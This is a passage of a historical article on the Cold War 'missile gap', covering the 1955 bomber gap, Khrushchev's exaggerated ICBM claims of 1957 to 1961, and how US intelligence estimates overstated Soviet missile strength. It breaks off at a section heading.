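# The missile gap, Soviet bluffing and the 1961 Gilpatric speech

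## Bombers, missiles and Soviet secrecy before 1957

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets able to carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. From 1957 to 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed an ICBM force he did not have, and many Americans believed that Moscow was ahead or soon would be. Photographs from the first American spy satellites and reports from a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, then showed that the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said so publicly on 21 October 1961. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by two retired CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, attributes the American mistake to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet missile tests. Secrecy, poor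 collection and bias had already produced a false alarm about Soviet aircraft, the "bomber gap", in 1955.

### What the missile changed

Until the late 1950s the Soviet Union could attack American cities only with bombers, and few of its bombers were suitable. Its standard nuclear bombers, the Tu-4 and the Tu-16, could just reach North America on one-way missions. A bomber would also take many hours to cross the Arctic, exposed to radar and then to fighters. An ICBM would take about half an hour, and no country had a weapon that could stop it. David (2020) explains in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* that speed and the lack of any defence made missiles the most threatening way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Medium-range missiles, with a reach of roughly 700 to 1,100 nautical miles, could hit Europe from Soviet soil but not the United States.

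Strategists distinguish a first strike, a nuclear attack launched before the enemy's, from a second strike, the retaliation with whatever weapons survive. A country relies on its second strike to deter attack, so it must worry about losing its weapons on the ground. In the mid-1950s the American second strike depended on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which were parked in the open on a limited number of airfields. In the spring of 1953 analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had warned in a top-secret study that a surprise attack by Soviet bombers could catch them there.

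SAC could hope for some warning of a bomber attack. In a March 1956 estimate, whose text is in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet planners would want to give as little warning as possible but still destroy or neutralise American nuclear forces. It was hard to do both with bombers, because a large raid took preparation and a long flight. The agencies thought the Soviets could not count on surprising both the United States and its overseas bases. ICBMs would make this easier, because they could be launched from deep inside Soviet territory and would leave SAC less time than most of its crews then needed to take off.

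The attacker would not need very many missiles. In a hypothetical case with bombers on fifty bases and an even chance that each missile would destroy its target, two missiles per base, or a hundred in all, would leave twelve or thirteen bases intact on average. Four per base would leave about three. Even then, the bombers from three bases could deliver dozens of nuclear weapons, and a Soviet leader would have to stake his country on untried missiles all arriving close together. But the arithmetic explains why Americans could worry about a few hundred missiles even though they had far more bombers than the Soviets.

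Estimators came to count launchers, the pads or silos from which missiles take off. The first Soviet ICBM, known in the West as the SS-6, needed massive ground equipment and up to twenty hours of preparation. A spare missile waiting behind the pad would have launched long after any surviving American bombers were in the air, so the number of launchers limited the size of the opening salvo. Launchers were also easier to find than missiles. *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018) points out that the Soviets kept their ICBMs in buildings at the launch sites before silos came into use in the mid-1960s. Overhead cameras could photograph the pads but not the missiles stored indoors.

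### A closed country

In the early 1950s the West had no overhead photography of the Soviet Union and few other sources of intelligence. Stalin had restored harsh peacetime security after the Second World War. By Bird and Bird's account, the authorities watched even visiting communists closely, barred Westerners from most of the country, and punished citizens who had dealings with them. Khrushchev only partly loosened these rules. For most of the decade no Western service had an agent in the Soviet military with access to the missile programmes.

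According to the CIA's internal history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), secret agents, observant travellers, wiretaps and intercepted mail had largely failed as intelligence methods by 1949. The main source of current information on Soviet military installations was the questioning of returning prisoners of war. The Soviets had also taken German rocket engineers east to rebuild and improve Hitler's V-2. When these engineers came home, British and American interrogators learned from them the names of Soviet scientists and the location of several sites. But the Soviets ran a separate missile programme that the Germans never saw, and according to David, no missile that the Germans had worked on ever entered service.

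Spying on the Soviet Union from the air was dangerous. In the late 1940s American crews flew through gaps in the Soviet radar chain, and one went 450 miles inland to photograph the Siberian city of Igarka. In April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy patrol aircraft over the Baltic, and from that year they attacked planes that merely came near the border.

Equipment outside the Soviet Union did better. In Turkey, the American services began building large radio intercept stations in 1953, and from 1955 an Air Force radar at Diyarbakir tracked missiles from the Soviet test range at Kapustin Yar. Analysts could use the tracks to work out how far a missile had flown, but not how many the Soviets had built or where the finished ones had gone. As late as 1957, the committee that coordinated missile intelligence reported having almost no data on the factories.

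The Soviets did display weapons in their parades. Western military attachés photographed the May Day and November processions and flypasts in Moscow, and David judges that these pictures often captured weapons that other photography missed. They were good evidence of what a weapon looked like but poor evidence of how many existed, because the Soviets chose what to display.

### How the agencies reached an estimate

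The government used this fragmentary evidence to produce National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed judgements of its intelligence agencies. The agencies contributed material, a CIA staff called the Office of National Estimates wrote a draft, and representatives of the agencies argued over the wording. The text then went to the agencies' chiefs for approval, sitting as the Intelligence Advisory Committee (from 1958 the United States Intelligence Board). The cover of one NIE, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955), lists seven participants: the CIA, the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy, Air Force and Joint Staff, and the Atomic Energy Commission.

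An intelligence chief who disagreed with an estimate could put his dissent in a footnote. In 1951 the Director of Naval Intelligence said in a footnote that the Soviets were unlikely to choose general war in 1952, while his colleagues would agree only to a guarded statement. Disagreement could also change the main text. Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the CIA suggested in April 1950 that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department all objected, and two months later the CIA dropped the point.

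Several features of the estimating system pushed its numbers upward. Government directives confined the CIA largely to economic and scientific questions and left military intelligence to the armed services. The Air Force therefore supplied the figures for Soviet bombers, and it could use a high figure to argue for more bombers of its own. This interest could affect even an honest analyst's estimates because there was so little evidence to contradict them. Garthoff, who worked on estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, stresses that estimators also leaned toward the most plausible bad case for reasons unrelated to budgets. They thought that too low a figure might bring defeat, while too high a figure would only lead to stronger defenses than necessary. Nobody directly asked policymakers whether they wanted to prepare for the most likely threat or the worst one.

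In the March 1956 estimate, the agencies admitted that their evidence was incomplete and in places fragmentary, and that they had based their long-range projection partly on what Soviet leaders would probably think they needed. They assumed that those leaders would consider it essential to be able to hit American nuclear forces, and that for some years only aircraft could do most of this. They concluded that the Soviets would need a large bomber programme, but added that they might shift their effort to missiles.

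### The bomber gap

The alarm centred on the Myasishchev M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that NATO called the Bison and that seemed to be the Soviet counterpart to the American B-52. One Bison flew over Moscow on May Day 1954, according to the CIA's *May Day Parade* (1954), a briefing for the National Security Council. During rehearsals for the 1955 parade, Western observers saw as many as ten in formation.

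The CIA's *May Day* (1955), a briefing dated 27 April, contains the reasoning that led from that sighting to a much higher estimate of Soviet bomber production. The agencies had expected series production to start no earlier than the third quarter of 1955 and to put 50 heavy jets in service by the middle of 1957. The Air Force now argued that if ten could fly at once, at least seventeen must exist, so production must have begun in August 1954. A factory that had started then could turn out 55 aircraft by the end of 1955 and, as its rate climbed to 13 a month, 247 by the end of 1957. Only the ten aircraft had been observed. The rest of the argument depended on assumptions about how many bombers are fit to fly on a given day, how Soviet factories worked, and whether the government wanted hundreds of Bisons.

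The alarm soon became public. On 22 May the trade magazine *Aviation Week* wrote that every American should be shocked by the growth of Soviet air power, and accused senior civilian officials of hiding what had flown over Moscow. Papers Past's *New Russian Planes* is a press report of the article.

In the popular version, however, the scare began later, on Aviation Day in July 1955, when the Soviets supposedly tricked observers by flying the same bombers past the stands more than once at Tushino airfield in Moscow. Accounts differ on the details. In the CIA's version, ten Bisons returned in a different formation, so spectators thought they saw at least twenty and analysts inferred a fleet of up to forty. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says that ten bombers, including both Bisons and Bears (a new turboprop type), passed six times. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives a figure of about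 thirty Bisons, and in another common version ten were followed by eighteen.

The CIA's account is the most careful of these. It says the aircraft "appear to have been" the same ones and that ten was "probably" the entire production run, citing a later book by the historian Lawrence Freedman. Repeated passes are quite plausible. In June 1955 the agency had noticed a surprising new Soviet policy of seeking international publicity for aircraft designs (*Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans*, 1955), but that policy is weak evidence that the Soviets flew the same aircraft past more than once.

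Whatever happened at Tushino, it cannot have started the bomber gap, because the Air Force had reached its figure of 247 more than two months earlier. It based that figure on ten aircraft seen in the air together, a count that planes circling back could not have inflated. David therefore dates the controversy from the April briefing. The flypast may well have reinforced an overestimate that analysts had already made from a genuine count. That count was a poor guide to the size of the fleet. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) again reports ten Bisons over Red Square two years later.

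Meanwhile, projections of the Soviet heavy bomber force grew. The Soviets displayed the Bear bomber at Tushino, apparently in series production, and in 1957 analysts found evidence that they were developing in-flight refuelling. By Garthoff's figures, analysts projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers in estimates made between 1955 and 1957. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

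The correction came largely from the U-2, a glider-like jet that Lockheed designed to cruise at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. President Eisenhower approved it in 1954, and in July 1956 its pilots photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. Photo interpreters found none at any of the bases, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. Because of this, the White House refused Air Force requests for extra B-52s, and Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later spoke of "million-dollar" photography.

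Empty runways at nine bases did not prove that the factories were idle, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* also cautions. U.S. intelligence agencies kept overstating Soviet heavy bomber production until the end of 1957. Their estimates fell to realistic levels in 1958, after CIA analysts had studied the aircraft plants using U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence.

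In November 1956, the CIA began giving out lower figures for the Soviet Bison bomber without disclosing that they were based on U-2 photographs. Some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the earlier figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered the lower ones to save money. Officials who knew about the U-2 could not answer these accusations. Many of the CIA's own analysts were not cleared to see the photographs.

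The agencies correctly judged that the Soviets wanted to be able to strike the United States, but they were wrong about the means. Moscow apparently never found the Bison satisfactory, and by the late 1950s at the latest it had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. In March 1957, the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviets were developing an ICBM, but estimated that they would probably have a prototype ready for operational use in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff considers that forecast nearly right, but the agencies abandoned it later that year, after the first Soviet ICBM test and the launch of Sputnik.

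## What Khrushchev claimed and what he had, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet claims began with a real missile test. On 26 August 1957 the news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an ICBM, or "super-long-range" rocket, and could now send missiles to any part of the globe. On 4 October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces the American alarm to these two events. By January 1960 Khrushchev was claiming mass production and a lead of several years, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational ICBM launchers.

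Most of Khrushchev's wording survives in two American studies from the time. In *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign broadcasts for the CIA, listed every public statement he had made by that April about producing ICBMs. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (1960), by the CIA analysts Gallagher and Southard, has longer extracts from his speeches and interviews. Both studies rely on translations, and in places the choice of English word matters a good deal.

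### The first claims

Until the summer of 1957 Soviet editors kept claims about rockets modest. In January Reuters reported that Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, had told Indian cadets about "super-long-range weapons" that could reach the farthest point on the globe. TASS changed this to "long-distance rockets" and long-range aircraft. Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service found the first claim for rockets alone in an article by Marshal Vasilevsky in the army newspaper *Red Star* on 14 August. The new ICBM first flew successfully a week later, on 21 August.

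Khrushchev started cautiously. On 7 October, three days after Sputnik, he told James Reston of the *New York Times* that the United States did not have the rocket yet but would get it. He became much bolder in November, in three interviews with Western journalists that Soviet media also carried.

On 2 November Khrushchev told the *Toronto Telegram* that "the production of ICBMs" had solved the problem of delivering a thermonuclear warhead anywhere, according to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation. The analysts counted this as the first public Soviet reference to producing the weapon. Gallagher and Southard took their text from a Soviet bulletin in Canada, which has "the producing of" intercontinental missiles. That wording could mean merely that the Soviets had built one.

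On 14 November he told Henry Shapiro of the United Press that "the intercontinental ballistic missile is a settled question." He said his engineers had developed a hydrogen warhead for it, but admitted that they had tested the missile with blanks. According to a TIME report that month, he told anyone who doubted him, "let's have a peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match". It was a safe challenge, since the Americans had not yet flown an ICBM over its full range. A contest would also have shown only whose rocket flew better, not how many each side had. The magazine's writer remarked that this was Khrushchev's most extravagant bragging yet, and that the world was less sure than ever that it was just bragging.

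Eight days later he told the American newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst Jr. that "we now possess the absolute weapon". But he also said that being first would allow the Soviet Union to "accumulate the necessary stock of rockets" if disarmament talks failed, which implies it did not have that stock yet. Another journalist in the room, Bob Considine, asked whether Soviet missiles were already trained on American bases. Khrushchev replied that this was a question for the Chief of the General Staff.

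### From "set up" to "mass production"

Khrushchev added little to his missile claims for most of 1958. Between November 1958 and February 1959 he described ICBM production in stronger terms almost every month, and in January 1960 he went further still.

| Date | Audience | Khrushchev on ICBM production |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1958 | Election meeting in Kalinin | An ICBM "has been produced" |
| 14 November 1958 | Communist Party Central Committee | Production "has been successfully set up" (*nalazheno*) |
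| 4 January 1959 | Belorussian Supreme Soviet | The Soviet Union is first in "creation and production" |
| 27 January 1959 | 21st Party Congress | "Serial production" (*seriinoye proizvodstvo*) "has been organized" (*organizovano*) |
| 5 February 1959 | Closing speech to the congress | Serial production is not "an idle boast" |
| 13 February 1959 | Machine-building works in Ryazan | Serial production "mastered" (*osvoyeno*) |
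| 14 January 1960 | Supreme Soviet of the USSR | "Several years ahead" in "creation and mass-production" |

Analysts at the Foreign Broadcast Information Service compared the Russian words Khrushchev used. To them, *nalazheno* suggested that the Soviets were just getting an operation going, *organizovano* that they might have moved past this stage, and *osvoyeno* that they had mastered the work. Khrushchev therefore seemed to be reporting steady progress, but how much he was claiming depended on the meaning of *seriinoye* ("serial"). P. D. Lebedev, a Soviet engineer visiting the United States, told the *New York Times* that serial production was a stage between making prototypes and mass production. Soviet media never carried his explanation.

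Khrushchev's claim became stronger in English translation. The official Soviet translation service, Sovinformburo, rendered *seriinoye* as "serial" in the speech of 27 January and as "volume" from 5 February onward. The American intelligence agencies went further. In an estimate of November 1959, which Bird and Bird include in their account, they quoted his sentence of 5 February as a claim to have organised "mass production", the stage that, by Lebedev's definition, the Soviets had not reached.

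Some of the changes made the claims weaker, which makes it less likely that there was a plan behind each one. Sovinformburo translated *osvoyeno* as "started", although Soviet dictionaries gave its main meaning as "mastered". The first TASS summary of the January congress quoted Dmitri Ustinov, a senior official, as saying that "various types of ICBMs" were in serial production. Later versions mentioned only "military rockets of all types and purposes", which could mean short-range ones. A year later Khrushchev himself restored the stronger claim when he told the Supreme Soviet about mass production of intercontinental rockets "of various types", although the only type then in service was the one that had launched Sputnik.

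Soviet officials made some of their boldest claims in private. According to the CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM capability* (1959), a Soviet delegate named Usachev told an American over dinner in late 1958, at the Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack, that ICBMs were in mass production and that operational bases already existed "in more than token number". A year earlier, in New York, he had told another American that the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs to destroy the United States, and that 50 to 100 would be enough. Khrushchev told Senator Hubert Humphrey in December 1958 that a Soviet ICBM had a range of about 8,000 miles, a figure that Soviet media never published.

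In other private conversations Khrushchev was more candid. After interviewing him in October 1958, the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he was confident in his shorter-range missiles, which threatened Germany and Turkey, but heard nothing to suggest that Soviet long-range missiles had broken the stalemate with the United States or were about to. In June 1959 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the Soviet Union spent 30 billion roubles on missiles over the next five or six years, it could destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe. "I am talking about potentialities," he added. Five months earlier, he had told the party congress that serial production was under way.

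Histories of the missile gap often quote Khrushchev as telling Soviet journalists in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Gallagher and Southard's extracts skip from 31 October 1959 to 14 January 1960, so this report relies on later accounts for the figure. Even as usually quoted, he did not give the missiles' range, and they could have been medium-range. There is firmer contemporary evidence for a vaguer claim. *Summit "The Earlier the Better"*, a newspaper report of 3 December 1959, has him saying that the Soviet Union had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to "raze to the ground" all its potential enemies if they attacked.

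The other boast is that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages. In *MAD, not Marx*, a study based on Soviet archives, Craig and Radchenko (2018) call it famous but give no date or source, so for this boast, too, we have only a later report.

Khrushchev's speech of 14 January 1960 is well documented and went further than his earlier ones. He said that the Western powers did not have as many rockets as the Soviet Union, or as good, though they might "sooner or later" catch up. He said that rockets were replacing almost all of the air force, so the country could reduce its armed forces without losing firepower. He also said that a surprise attack could not disarm the Soviet Union, because it was siting its missiles with "duplication and triplication" and could fire from reserve positions. He described this system in the present tense ("We are creating such a system"), although most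 of it had yet to be built.

### A good space launcher and a poor weapon

The rocket behind Khrushchev's claims was the R-7, which NATO countries called the SS-6 and its makers called the Semyorka, or "number seven". Sergei Korolyov led its design. According to Bird and Bird, it weighed about 500,000 pounds, had about a million pounds of thrust and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. It could send that warhead thousands of miles, so it had ample power to put a satellite into orbit.

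The R-7's size made it a good space launcher but an awkward weapon. Its ground equipment was slow and expensive to build. The rocket also burned its fuel with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled and ready for weeks at a time. The long preparation before launch was a serious weakness in a weapon, though it mattered little for a satellite.

In the extracts from his memoirs in TIME, Khrushchev recalls that talks with Korolyov made him worry that an enemy could destroy the Semyorka before the Soviets could launch it. The missile stood on a pad like "a huge tabletop", which reconnaissance planes or satellites could easily find. Americans feared a similar attack on their bomber bases, but a force of four launchers was much easier to destroy. If each attacking weapon had an even chance of destroying its target, eight weapons would leave one launcher on average, and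 sixteen would probably leave none.

The Soviet leaders limited the R-7 to a token force and waited for better missiles. They deployed it at only one operational site, Plesetsk in northern Russia. They may have planned another at Polyarnyy Ural, but work there stopped in 1959 for reasons that CIA historians could not establish. Later American analysis, which Bird and Bird reproduce, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at four in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. Craig and Radchenko say that the Soviets had about a dozen ICBMs when the first ones entered service around the turn of 1960. This need not conflict with the figure of four, which is for launchers rather than missiles. On either count, the force was far too small to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground.

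The increase after 1961 came from a second generation of missiles, the SS-7 and SS-8, which the Soviets began testing in the early 1960s. At the start of testing, in October 1960, a missile exploded on its pad and burned dozens of people to death, among them Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces. The missile was an R-16, which the West called the SS-7, although TIME lists the explosion among the failures of the Semyorka. The R-16's designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette in a protected room.

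Khrushchev also claimed credit for the idea of hiding missiles in underground shafts, which he said came from his work as a miner and as a supervisor on the Moscow Metro. His engineers told him it would not work. A year or more later his son Sergei, a missile engineer, read in an American journal that the United States was replacing its launch pads with silos. Khrushchev then ordered work to start, though he thought the conversion was not complete until after he had left office in 1964. A retired politician's account of his own foresight should be treated with some caution, but he had no reason to invent the weakness of the open pads, and that weakness helps to explain why he built so few of them.

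### How the bluff worked

Khrushchev could bluff because he had real achievements. American radars and listening posts picked up the missile tests, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. He encouraged people to treat success in space as proof of military strength. He told Hearst that the Soviet Union had only to replace an ICBM's warhead with instruments to turn it into a satellite launcher, and could launch ten or twenty satellites the next day. In January 1959, after a Soviet probe had flown past the Moon and into orbit around the Sun, he told the party congress that a country able to send a rocket that far could obviously hit any spot on earth. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, who had replaced Zhukov as defence minister, asked the same congress: "What other proof is needed of the rocket might of the Soviet power?"

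A space launch showed that the rocket could lift a heavy load and reach a great speed, but not that a warhead could survive its fall through the atmosphere or land near its target, or that crews could fire the missile at short notice. Nor did it show how many missiles the Soviets had. The Soviets published very little on any of these points. Foreign Broadcast Information Service analysts found only one specific claim about the missile's performance, in a May 1958 article by an engineer captain in a magazine for civilian volunteers. He gave the ICBM a range of more than 8,000 kilometres and an error of at most 10 to 20 kilometres. No Soviet leader repeated these figures.

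While Khrushchev talked about production, other speakers and writers claimed that the armed forces already had the missile. Malinovsky said in February 1958 that they had rockets of "super-long range", and a year later Marshal Vasily Chuikov wrote in *Izvestia* that the army was equipped with ICBMs. In November 1958 a Belorussian radio station reported that "intercontinental rockets" had passed through Minsk in the parade for the anniversary of the revolution, which is unlikely because the R-7 was so large and cumbersome. Together, these claims could easily give the impression that the Soviets had tested an ICBM, mass-produced it and given it to the troops, when only the testing had happened on any scale.

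Secrecy made Khrushchev's exaggerations hard to detect, even inside the Soviet Union. In his memoirs, he recalls a map exercise in the 1950s at which he interrupted a naval officer who was confidently describing how he was sinking the enemy fleet. Khrushchev asked whether he had allowed for missiles launched from aircraft, and the officer said he had never heard of such weapons. "All this information must be classified," Khrushchev told him, and the leadership decided to tell its commanders more. If a Soviet commander did not know what weapons his own side had, few people outside the missile programme could have known that Khrushchev was exaggerating.

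Finally, he had listeners who were ready to believe him. Newspaper readers often got the claim without its qualifications. *Production Of Rockets* (1959), a brief item in New Zealand's *Press*, reports that Russia had "started production" of intercontinental rockets and mentions the Sputniks. Khrushchev noticed that people believed him. At Ryazan he said that some Western leaders had begun to doubt the claim of serial production, but had then stopped and declared that if the Russians said so, it must be true.

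American intelligence officers had more reason to be careful, and to some extent they were. Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 395th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that two days after the congress speech, Allen Dulles told Eisenhower's advisers that, after considerable study, the most careful translation of Khrushchev's claim was "serialized production". Dulles said this fitted American estimates, in which the first few ICBMs would come off the production line in 1959, and added that Khrushchev had not claimed to be ahead of those estimates. But the match was weak confirmation of either the claim or the estimates, because the estimates rested largely on assumptions and a modest claim would have fitted them whether or not it was true.

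In February or March 1959 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, asked for the propaganda study, and the analysts finished it in April. They wanted to use Soviet statements to learn about the state of the missile programme. They showed in detail how the wording had changed and treated the changes as possible signs of real progress in the factories. In June Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor wrote an assessment of the study. According to Bird and Bird, they accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing ICBMs, as Inlow had already done in a January memorandum for the White House.

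The analysts' mistake is easier to understand given what they knew. The Soviets were still testing the R-7, and countries do not usually keep testing a missile they have decided not to deploy in quantity. The analysts could not see the factories, so a statement by the head of the Soviet government, repeated in public and published in *Pravda*, was some of the best evidence they had. But Khrushchev could have made it just as easily if it were false. Gallagher and Southard read his words with great care and rightly concluded that he did not think he had a decisive advantage, yet their January 1960 paper still began with "the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities".

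### What the bluff was for

Khrushchev did not want a nuclear war. Craig and Radchenko say he came to this view in the mid-1950s and cite, among other evidence, a biography by his son Sergei. In 1954 Khrushchev read an article by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, warning that the massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. By Sergei's account, he telephoned Kurchatov, who told him the article understated the danger. Khrushchev concluded that no sane leader would start such a war. He also concluded that he could safely use the fear of one to get what he wanted. The Suez crisis of 1956 strengthened this belief. Moscow sent threatening letters to Britain and France, which had invaded Egypt. They abandoned the invasion for other reasons, but Khrushchev took the credit.

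One purpose of the missile claims was to protect the Soviet Union from attack. On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev complained that American generals thought their country was safe because the Soviet Union "still has few intercontinental rockets". A state that believed its rival could not hit back, he said, might be tempted to start a war while it had the chance. This was propaganda, but it also described his position quite well. He had few ICBMs, they were exposed, and American bombers surrounded the Soviet Union. Admitting this would have left him relying on American restraint.

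Khrushchev does not seem to have thought he needed anything like the force he claimed. He said his General Staff had estimated that it would take 300 ICBMs to destroy the United States completely, and he knew he had far fewer. But he returned from his American visit in September 1959 convinced that Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many. He therefore saw his few missiles as a deterrent already, and he exaggerated to make sure the Americans did too.

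Khrushchev also expected the missiles to save money. In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1959 he asked his colleagues how any country could attack the Soviet Union if Soviet missiles could wipe it off the face of the earth. He proposed cutting the armed forces by 1 to 1.5 million men, to below 2.5 million, and spending the savings on the economy. The leadership agreed within a week, and he announced the cuts in the speech of 14 January. The claim to be several years ahead therefore also reassured Soviet citizens and soldiers that a smaller army would not leave them weaker. He probably believed the core of this argument, since he also made it to his colleagues in secret, though he was trying to persuade them too.

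Khrushchev most hoped to make gains in Berlin. West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied, lay deep inside communist East Germany. On 10 November 1958 he announced that he would hand control of access to the city to the East Germans. Four days later he claimed that ICBM production had been "set up", and on 27 November he gave the Western powers six months to leave. He made the claims of serial production during those six months. The timing fits an attempt to frighten the West, but the occasions for the claims were a new economic plan and a party congress, neither of which he had arranged because of Berlin.

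Khrushchev put the chance of a general war over Berlin at about five per cent, which proved more than he would accept. In January 1959 he sent his colleague Anastas Mikoyan to Washington to explain that his demand was not an ultimatum, and the deadline passed without any change in the city. He kept making threats. According to TIME's *Berlin*, one observer had counted nearly 150 instances of rocket-rattling in five years by the time of the second Berlin crisis in 1961. Horelick and Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965) treats the whole campaign as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain.

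Khrushchev also wanted to impress his allies, above all China. On 31 July 1958 he told Mao Zedong that, now that the Soviet Union had the intercontinental missile, "We also hold America by the throat." According to Craig and Radchenko, the boast backfired badly. Three weeks later, without consulting Moscow, Mao began shelling islands held by Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. They think Mao was testing Khrushchev's claim. Khrushchev felt obliged to warn Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would answer a nuclear attack on China in kind, and so risked a war over islands that meant little to him. The following year Khrushchev broke a promise to give China a prototype atomic bomb.

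## How American estimates overshot, 1957 to 1960

Khrushchev gave few figures for his missile force, so the American intelligence agencies had to produce their own estimates for the Pentagon to use in planning its forces. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers for the middle of 1961, when the Soviet Union had four. Every agency overestimated, including those with a reason to keep the number low.

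### Five hundred missiles

In March 1957, before Sputnik, US intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. On 10 December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate, brought the date forward by about two years. It predicted that the Soviets would have ten prototype missiles, with trained crews and finished launch sites, sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. A hundred missiles could follow about a year later, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. A CIA briefing note from the next day, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), puts the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

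The new evidence was four launches from Tyuratam, a Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. Two had put Sputniks into orbit. The other two, on 21 August and 7 September, had apparently been missile tests, but the agencies could judge how far the missiles could fly only from Soviet announcements and the length of the test range, about 3,500 nautical miles. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that these two launches had been rehearsals for the satellites and that actual ICBM testing had not begun. His colleagues thought this made little difference, since early flights would mainly test engines and stage separation either way.

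Nobody had seen a factory or an operational launch site for the missile. The agencies wrote that they had chosen 500 "arbitrarily", to work out whether the Soviet economy could support a force of that size. They imagined 50 bases with five launchers each, and production rising to 40 missiles a month. One version put the missiles on 50 trains of 110 to 120 wagons each, with about 500 miles of new sidings. Another put them in underground sites that would take up to two years to build. The agencies estimated the cost at 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars, which they thought the Soviet Union could well afford.

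This study assessed what the Soviets could do. But the agencies also wrote that Moscow would seek a "substantial" ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and defined "substantial" in a footnote as 500 missiles. Together, these statements amounted to a forecast, although the agencies admitted they had no evidence that the Soviets were planning this particular programme.

Fred Kaplan, a journalist whose chapter on the missile gap Bird and Bird reprint, explains the figure differently. The Air Force had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet intercontinental bombers, and by his account it applied the same number to missiles when the bombers failed to appear. That is possible, but nothing in the December estimate connects the two figures, and people also tend to pick round numbers like 500 when they have no evidence. Even if the number was arbitrary, it looked alarming because the United States then planned,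 according to Kaplan, to have only 24 ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

### A slow retreat

The agencies had expected the Soviets to need 20 to 50 flight tests before the missile was reliable enough to use, and to work up to three or four a month. By August 1958, a year after the first test, the agencies had detected between four and six full-range flights. At that rate, even 20 tests would have taken three to five years. Yet the agencies pushed back their forecast date for the first ten missiles only to 1959, and for 500 missiles to 1961 or "at the latest" 1962. The State Department's text of this estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explains in footnotes that the figures of 100 and 500 were again arbitrary and did not represent probable Soviet stockpiles.

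Howard Stoertz, a Soviet specialist who had worked on the estimates, reviewed the episode for the CIA's leadership in November 1968. He wrote that the estimators had intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments" (in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970). They could not tell whether a lull at Tyuratam meant that the Soviets had run into trouble, changed their plans or were just modifying the missile. But the original figure had no evidence behind it, so it made no sense to adjust it gradually.

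In August 1959 Allen Dulles called in the Hyland panel, a group of missile engineers and officers named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Parkinson and Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird reprint, describe its conclusions. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had known of ten tests at Tyuratam and had expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by July 1959. The actual total was only 25. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not the crash effort that the agencies had suspected in 1957. It expected the Soviets to deploy only ten missiles in the short term, at Polyarnyy Ural, and no more than 400 to 500 in the longer term, which could be operational by late 1962.

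The panel therefore took the missing tests to mean that the Soviets were moving more slowly toward a large force. Moscow had in fact decided to build very few of these missiles, which was also consistent with the shortfall. The panel had a reason not to infer this, since the R-7 tests were continuing and nobody had found any sign of a successor. The panel was also right about the weight of both the rocket and its warhead.

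In November 1959 the agencies adopted the panel's view of the pace of the Soviet missile program. They assumed "for planning purposes" that the Soviets would have their first ten operational missiles by 1 January 1960, but did not yet forecast the size of the force.

### One factory or two

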